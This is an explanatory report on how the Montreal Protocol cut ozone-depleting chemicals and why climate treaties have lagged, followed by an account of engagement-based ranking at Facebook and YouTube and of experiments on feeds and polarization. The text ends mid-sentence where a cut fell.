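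The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

The theory was plausible, but estimates of the eventual ozone loss varied. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, after many consumers had stopped buying them, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

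Waiting for certainty was costly because CFCs last so long. If *S* is the amount in the air, *E* is yearly emissions and τ is the average lifetime in years, then

d*S*/d*t* = *E* − *S*/τ

In the mid-1980s the air held about 20 times as much CFC-12, the main refrigerant, as industry emitted each year. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years, so natural processes removed only about a fifth as much as industry added. Emissions would have had to fall by 80 per cent just to stop the amount from growing, and halving them would only have slowed the growth.

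In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. Researchers later found that icy clouds in the polar winter convert chlorine from inactive compounds into a form that sunlight splits in spring. Aircraft measurements in August and September 1987 gave strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole, but governments signed the ozone treaty that September, before scientists had published the results.

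### How the Montreal Protocol works

The 1987 Montreal Protocol scheduled cuts in the production and consumption of CFCs, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Countries weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so they could start with whichever CFCs were cheapest to replace. The first schedule would only have halved CFC use, which was too little by the calculation above, and the members soon tightened it.

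| Meeting | CFCs in richer countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1998–99 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Fund for poorer countries; new solvents added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Limits on HCFCs, the first CFC substitutes |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Cuts in HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate |

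Countries were able to tighten the ozone treaty quickly partly because of its voting rules. A two-thirds majority can bring forward the phase-out date for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every member without fresh ratification, which is needed only when adding new chemicals.

Expert panels give the members the information for such votes. One assesses the atmosphere and reports every three or four years, according to *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. Another, staffed largely by engineers from companies that used the chemicals, reviews the substitutes. These engineers knew where the chemicals were easy to replace, and their firms wanted to be ready for the next cut.

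The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members may not trade CFCs with them or import products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A company therefore gains little by moving a factory to a country outside the treaty.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India would not join without money as well. Members created a fund in 1990 that pays the extra cost of switching, and both countries joined by 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million left unspent from earlier. The Secretariat calls this adequate, but the fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press'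 *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### The illicit CFC-11 and other leaks

By 2010 every member of the ozone treaty was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Annual emissions were about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, higher than in the previous decade. They suspected new production in eastern Asia.

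The Environmental Investigation Agency then approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes a year.

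The episode is good evidence for checking reports against independent measurements, since official figures had shown no problem for about six years. Luck also helped, because the stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Large parts of the global South have no such stations. At the 2026 meeting, the members discussed building more but, according to the Secretariat, could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also postponed a decision on illegal trade.

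Reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, still do not match the amount in the air, and the treaty's members agreed only to encourage countries to share data. Some harmful emissions are legal because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these exempt uses are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

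### The state of the ozone layer

Members of the ozone treaty have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

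The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show much about the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million from 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. The hole measured 10.5 million square miles, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. Researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

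### Why climate agreements have struggled

People who want to control other global risks, including advanced AI, often cite the ozone treaty as a model, so it matters why it worked. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein compared it with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the ozone treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates of $12 billion in benefits to the United States and $325 billion in costs.

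The exact ratios are not very reliable. The ozone benefits extend far into the future, while the Kyoto figures come from an economic model that assumes fairly low damage from warming, and the treaty set no limits for China or India. But the difference between the ratios is so large that the United States probably did have a selfish reason to give up CFCs and a much weaker one to accept Kyoto.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), put more weight on the treaty's design, especially its limits on trade. As an invented example of how these limits work, suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a country 5 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 2 each. If every country cuts, each gains 15, but any one country would gain 3 more by not cutting. Now suppose that countries that cut stop trading with those that don't, and that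 each side loses 1 for every trading partner it loses.

| Other countries that cut | Result of cutting | Result of not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

Once more than six other countries have joined, a country does better by joining than by staying out. Below that number, no country wants to go first, so a treaty needs a large initial group. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. A threat to block trade with countries that stay out is harder to make over carbon dioxide, because almost every traded product involves burning fuel, and a country that blocked them all would do itself great harm.

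The CFC industry was also small. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and many companies and governments depend on the income. But the CFC substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when new limits looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when limits looked likely again. Governments subsidised solar power for years and its price fell, which suggests that climate policy can create substitutes too.

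Progress on climate has been slower. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that year's UN climate talks, puts expected warming at about 2.6 °C if countries carry out their current plans in full, compared with more than 4 °C in some projections made before the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The 2026 talks in Antalya ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

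The Kigali Amendment partly tests these explanations, because HFCs harm the climate and not the ozone layer. Relatively few companies make them, substitutes exist for many uses, and the treaty's fund and trade rules already apply. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year's fall is early evidence, and demand for air conditioning is growing fast. Still, governments that cannot agree on coal and oil have agreed to binding cuts in HFCs, which suggests that the structure of the industry matters at least as much as the kind of harm.

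## How platforms came to rank content by engagement, 2006 to 2021

Online platforms sell their audience's attention to advertisers, a business far older than the internet. Benjamin Day launched the New York *Sun* in 1833 at one cent a copy, when established papers cost six, and relied on advertisers for much of his income. He therefore needed a large circulation, so he printed police-court stories and, in 1835, an invented series about winged people on the Moon. In the twentieth century, American television networks priced their advertising slots by ratings, which the Nielsen company estimated from a sample of households. Editors and networks knew roughly how many people bought the paper or tuned in, but they gave everyone the same front page or programme. A platform can record what each user does with each item and use that record to choose what to show that user next.

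### From friends' updates to a predicted score

Facebook launched its News Feed, a single page of friends' updates, in September 2006. By 2010 it ordered the posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The formula multiplied the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of post, and newer posts scored higher. Engineers set the weights by hand, for example by giving photographs a higher weight than text.

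Machine learning later replaced most of these manual judgments. Under engagement-based ranking, a platform orders content by the engagement it expects each item to produce. For each user and post, a model estimates the probability of every possible action, such as a like or a comment, mainly from what similar users did with similar posts. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

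score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability of one action and *w*₁ is its weight. The model estimates the probabilities from data, and people at the company choose the weights. According to Narayanan's reconstruction from company statements and leaked documents, Facebook also adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster. To save computing time, platforms usually narrow the choice to a few hundred candidates before scoring, and afterwards they stop any one account from filling the feed.

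The choice of weights can reverse the order of posts. In this illustrative example, the model predicts a 0.10 chance that a user will like post A and a 0.01 chance that they will comment on it. For post B, it predicts a 0.04 chance of a like, 0.03 of a comment and 0.03 of an angry reaction.

| Weights for like, comment, angry | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | A |
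| 1, 15, 5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | B |
| 1, 15, 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | B |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Tie |

The user and the posts are the same in every row. Removing the weight on anger leaves B well ahead, because comments alone give it 0.45 points. The weight on comments would also have to fall from 15 to 3 for the two posts to tie.

Platforms rank posts by engagement because they get feedback on each one within moments, whereas a user may take months to decide to leave and may do so for many reasons. The economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that executives mainly care about long-run retention, which they track as the number of people who use the service each day. He writes that engagement-ranked feeds typically raise daily users by 1 to 9 per cent, and time spent by at least 10 per cent, compared with feeds that show the newest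 posts first. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, because platforms publish few of their tests.

Predicted engagement depends on a user's immediate reaction. That reaction is a reasonable guide to whether a joke is good, but a reader can't tell from a headline whether the story is true. Cunningham imagines honest publishers, who pick their most clickable true headlines, and dishonest ones, who pick their most clickable headlines whether true or false. The most clickable headlines are then false more often than average. Readers become somewhat sceptical, but they still click because an intriguing headline might be true.

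Spam and misleading headlines tend to disappoint people, so a platform that shows less of them usually keeps more of its users. Clickbait is therefore mostly a fault in the engagement measure, and the company has its own reasons to correct it. Abuse and fiercely partisan politics are harder to deal with. *Ranking by engagement* reports that cutting them often makes people use the platform less. The platform may therefore lose money by removing abusive posts, even though they can harm people other than the user who enjoys them.

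### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

By 2011, YouTube's recommendations rewarded videos for attracting views, so uploaders used misleading titles and sexualised preview images as clickbait. In March 2012 the company changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching, and it later announced that it was adjusting search in the same way. YouTube reasoned in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and that longer viewing would give its partners more opportunities to earn revenue.

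Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system*. ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, attributes the drop partly to people watching each video for longer. It also notes that some executives and video makers objected to the change. The company was willing to accept this fall in its most visible statistic, which supports Cunningham's view that it did not value clicks for their own sake.

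*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described the system that YouTube's engineers built for the new goal. One neural network selects candidates from the whole library, and another ranks them by expected watch time. Expected watch time is the average time a user would spend on a video each time YouTube recommends it, counting zero when the user doesn't click.

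To predict watch time, YouTube's engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The ordinary version learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of times people did not click. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that YouTube's version weights each click by the time watched and counts each failure to click once. The odds then become total watch time divided by the number of times people did not click.

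| | Misleading thumbnail | Match highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 240 |
| Weighted odds | 50/900 = 0.056 | 240/960 = 0.250 |
| Average minutes per showing | 0.050 | 0.240 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, while ranking by watch time puts the highlights first. The weighted odds equal the true average divided by 1 − *P*, where *P* is the share of showings that lead to a click, so the odds are close to the average when few people click. Here they are 11 per cent above the average for the misleading video and 4 per cent above it for the highlights.

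The method corrects for clicks that people regret within seconds, but not for an evening of watching they regret the next day. YouTube had ratings and surveys that could have helped, but the engineers trained the system on what people watched because they had far more of that data, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Narayanan. The engineers also did not choose the goal. When someone at a conference in 2017 asked Covington how engineers decided what to aim for, he answered, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric."

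### The billion-hour target and borderline videos

In autumn 2012 YouTube's managers set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That was about a fifth of the time people spent watching television, according to Efrati in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. Earlier that year the company had reported over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so viewing would have to grow more than sevenfold. Optimistic forecasts at the time were for 400 million hours a day by the end of 2016, according to ClickZ.

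YouTube reached the target in October 2016 and celebrated it in *You know what's cool* (2017). WBUR (2019) reports that about 700 million of the billion daily hours came from recommendations. The new ranking probably caused some of the growth, since viewing rose as soon as the company introduced it, but people were also buying smartphones and uploading far more video in these years.

Some employees worried about what people were watching. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, draws on interviews with more than twenty current and recent staff. Before he left Google in 2016, privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested that YouTube keep videos that nearly broke its rules but stop recommending them. The company rejected the idea. A former senior manager said that staff had been "so in the weeds trying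 to hit our goals" that they may not have looked beyond them.

Most of the people Bloomberg interviewed were anonymous, and some had left unhappy. A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else. She said that its recommendations had taken account of satisfaction surveys since 2017 and that it had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was also developing a "quality watch time" measure that would affect more than its recommendations.

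In January 2019 YouTube adopted roughly what Zunger had proposed. It began to demote "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, such as videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube said that this would affect less than 1 per cent of its videos, and that people could still find the demoted videos by searching. Human raters judge a sample of videos for accuracy and possible harm, and a model trained on their judgments assesses the rest.

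By that autumn, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019), Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The company compared a 28-day average in September and October with the level when it began to act. A drop of that size soon after a deliberate change is probably real, but it covers only viewing that came from these recommendations. If they had supplied half of all borderline viewing and the rest stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 35 per cent. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline, so its figure leaves out any that its model missed.

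The company denies that it profited from such videos. When it demoted salacious and tabloid material in 2015, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. This fits Cunningham's finding that low-quality content drives people away, but it does not show whether the same is true of political extremism. In early 2018 an employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a far-right American movement, into an experimental category. Two of Bloomberg's sources said the category ranked alongside music, sports and gaming in engagement. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the experiment.

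### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

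Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive for the change in internal documents. These were among thousands of pages that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied and given to Congress and the US securities regulator. The documents showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were writing fewer original posts. Staff never worked out exactly why, but feared that users might eventually leave. An internal training video gave both reasons for the change, an "ethical duty" to users and the risk of losing them.

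Facebook had little over a month to set the weights. Staff surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied records of their behaviour, according to KEYT, but they also used trial and error. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment, a message or another kind of reshare earned 30. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts comments at 15 to 30 points, so the earlier example used the low end of the range. Facebook measured its success by these points, and in Narayanan's reconstruction the ranking formula applied the same weights to users' predicted actions.

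The change largely succeeded by the company's measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts shared by close friends were also more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had become worse.

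Publishers complained too. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year, which gave him a commercial reason to object, but his complaint matched what politicians were telling Facebook's researchers.

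In April 2019 two of those researchers reported that the change had led one Polish party's social media team to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policies to do better on Facebook.

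### The later cuts to the weights

Facebook's data scientists identified a feature called "downstream MSI" as one of the problems. The ranking gave a post extra points if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshares, so the extra points helped harmful posts spread before Facebook could catch them. In early tests on civic and health content, giving fewer extra points reduced the spread of false posts.

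Staff had worried about the emoji reactions before the change took effect. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible," according to a Washington Post report quoted by beSpacific. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. That year Facebook dropped at the last moment a proposal to cut the weight of the emojis, as The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports. It cut their weight several times over the next two years.

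| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Smaller boost for predicted chains of reshares, on civic and health content |
| 2020 | Weight of a reshare cut from as much as 30 points to 1.5 |
| 2020 | Weight of emoji reactions cut to 1.5 points |
| September 2020 | Weight of the angry reaction cut to zero |
| August 2021 | Wider tests of a feed that gives less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

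Some critics think that press coverage exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave all five new emojis the same weight. The Cato Institute notes that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. Both points are correct, and they show that Facebook did not set out to reward anger. But the feed ranks individual posts, so a post that mainly made people angry still gained from the weight given to "angry" reactions.

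Nieman Lab (2021) describes internal findings that after Facebook cut the weight for anger to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before. Facebook could apparently have made this change years earlier with little loss to itself.

Facebook was less willing to make changes that reduced engagement. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the civic and health change to other content. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker version.

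The weight on comments stayed high in the first half of 2020. Narayanan suspects that cutting only the weight on reshares made divisive posts even more rewarding, since starting an argument reliably gets comments. The example above shows how this could happen, as comments kept post B ahead even without points for anger. But he is reasoning from the formula, and no leaked test confirms the effect.

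Facebook defended its overall approach. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. He attributed the 2021 change to the disadvantages of relying on engagement, which he said had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

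### Motives, internal tests and effects on society

The documents are strong evidence about motives because employees wrote them for colleagues, when few could have expected the public to read them, and recorded benefits as well as harms. Facebook wanted people to have more contact with friends and to keep using the service. When the two aims conflicted, as they did in Stepanov's meeting, Zuckerberg protected engagement. Zuckerberg has told Congress that increasing the time people spend on Facebook was never the goal. The 2018 change reduced that time, so his statement is more defensible than it may seem, but the company has warned investors for years that lower engagement could seriously harm its revenue.

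The internal tests are also credible on narrow questions. Most were A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups of users respond to different versions of a product. In 2018 Facebook turned off most of the ranking for some users, and within ten days they were spending 3 per cent less time on the site. Another test found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year, so a short test alone would have led the company to the wrong conclusion.

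Employees disagreed about what such results meant. In a May 2018 slideshow titled "Is Ranking Good?", one employee answered "Probably", but argued that ranking had made it too easy for people to collect friends they barely cared about. Colleagues disputed this in the comments, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The journalists call the collection of files fragmented, and it contains little from after mid-2020. Haugen chose what to copy, so the files may cover problems more than successes.

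A leaked 2019 analysis found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement than good ones. Cunningham warns that this pattern can be misleading if the analysts looked only at posts that users had seen. Facebook was already demoting low-quality content, so a low-quality post would reach people only if it was unusually engaging. The analysis would then show a link between low quality and engagement even if none existed among all the posts Facebook could have shown.

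The documents support the claim that some parties and publishers changed what they posted, but they are much weaker evidence of harm to society and do not establish the effect on voters. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour. In Spain, a security company found that insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have angered people under any ranking. Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* nevertheless states that the 2018 change contributed to the rise of echo chambers that could endanger democracy. Stone's reply does not rule out harm, since political divisions can be older than Facebook and still have grown because of it.

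Even a perfect A/B test would miss some of these effects. Suppose Facebook gives half of a country's users a calmer feed. Politicians still write angry posts for the other half, and everyone reads the same newspapers and lives under the same government. If the ranking makes politics nastier, both groups experience it, and the test will show almost no difference between them. Outside researchers have since run their own feed experiments. In one of them, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose. But these experiments also study individual users, so they have the same limitation.

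Comparing whole countries could capture more of the effect. Facebook reduced the boost for reshares more broadly in a few places it considered at risk, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But civil war broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020, and the army seized power in Myanmar three months later, so comparing politics there before and after the change would reveal little about ranking.

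## What experiments show about engagement ranking and information quality, 2018 to 2026

Facebook's internal tests did not settle whether engagement-based ranking makes people's understanding of the world less accurate, and only a handful of outside studies have tested what people knew. Other studies recorded what appeared in people's feeds, or asked how people felt about political opponents or whether they wanted to see the posts they were shown. The difference matters because a feed can fill up with insults without making anyone believe something false.

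### How false news spreads and who sees it

In the best-known study of false news, published in *Science* in 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people had tweeted between 2006 and 2017. They sorted the stories using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations. People were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Bots spread both about equally, so the difference came from human users.

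This is weak evidence against ranking, because Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. For most of the period, people saw posts in chronological order and still preferred to share the false ones. Fact-checkers also choose stories already in dispute, so the sample may not represent ordinary news.

A false story can spread widely even if few people see much false news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched about 16,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1 per cent of the users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Ceren Budak and four co-authors reviewed such studies in *Nature* in 2024 and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated among a small fringe who look for it. Studies of YouTube similarly found that many viewers reach extreme channels through subscriptions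 and links from other sites, whereas early critics had thought that its recommendations drew people towards extremism.

These low averages depend on a narrow definition of misinformation. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined survey experiments with Facebook's figures for views of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. They estimated that unflagged content that encouraged doubt, such as accurate news stories about rare deaths after vaccination, reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged content did. The estimate assumes that people react to a link on Facebook as they do in a survey, and it does not separate the effect of ranking from users' own sharing. Even so, it suggests that counting only links to fake news sites leaves out much of the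 content that misleads people.

### The 2020 election experiments

Only a platform can change its own ranking for a large random sample. Facebook (now Meta) agreed to do this with a group of academics for the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had consented. For three months, some saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

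People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Surveys detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

A second trial removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Participants saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less, but their political opinions did not measurably change. In a third trial, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that about 23,000 people saw from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third. They found no effect on eight measures of attitude, including belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than about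 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing people's feeds. That is a fair reading for changes to one person's feed over a few months. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* goes somewhat further, suggesting that we may not be able to blame the algorithm for polarization. But participants had used Facebook for years before the trials began, and the trials took place in the final months of a presidential campaign, when people are less likely to change their minds.

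### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook also changed the ranking during the experiment, adopting emergency "break glass" measures after the election to slow the spread of viral posts and claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counted 63 such changes, which the 2023 paper had not reported. For part of the trial, the group with the usual feed therefore saw a version with more safeguards than normal.

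In a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent from election day to early March 2021. The original trial found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures could have affected 51 of the trial's 91 days. If they lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent on those days and did not change the chronological feed's, the gap without them would have been about 32 per cent. This calculation is rough, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. It suggests that Facebook's ranked feed would still have shown less of this content than the chronological feed without the emergency measures, but that the measures widened the gap.

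The objection is weaker against the null results on attitudes. In the trials of reshares and like-minded sources, the emergency measures applied to both groups, so the comparison was still fair. The results may not hold in an ordinary year, though, because Facebook had already removed some of the material that might have changed people's minds.

Guess and colleagues had warned in the original paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. The editors of *Science* went further in *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), saying that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. This account of what they said comes from Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

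Critics also distrust the project's arrangement with Meta. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two academics from the project, argues that Meta's control over the data and the content classifiers makes the findings hard to replicate. As safeguards, the academics registered their analyses in advance, took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the work rigorous but called it "independence by permission", because Meta's staff knew what data existed and the academics could ask only for what they knew about. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argues that none of the new research outweighs the evidence from inside Meta. Most of that evidence concerns what spreads on Facebook and what parties choose to post, so both it and the null results on voters' attitudes can be right.

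### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

Later researchers worked without the platforms' help, usually with browser extensions that volunteers installed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet.

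The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, anger differed most, by 0.75 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical political tweet from the ranked feed expressed more anger than about 77 per cent of those in the chronological feed. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt somewhat worse about the other side and somewhat better about their own.

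Each person also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred the ranked set overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. In Twitter's own tests, ranking had made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what users said they valued, the problem Goodhart's law describes.

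Ranking the same tweets by each person's stated preferences made the feed less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one avoided most of this problem. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool could probably find more civil tweets from the other side.

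The study measured exposure and immediate reactions, not lasting attitudes. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, though they would normally have scrolled past many.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the final sample had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

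Turning it on moved opinions to the right.

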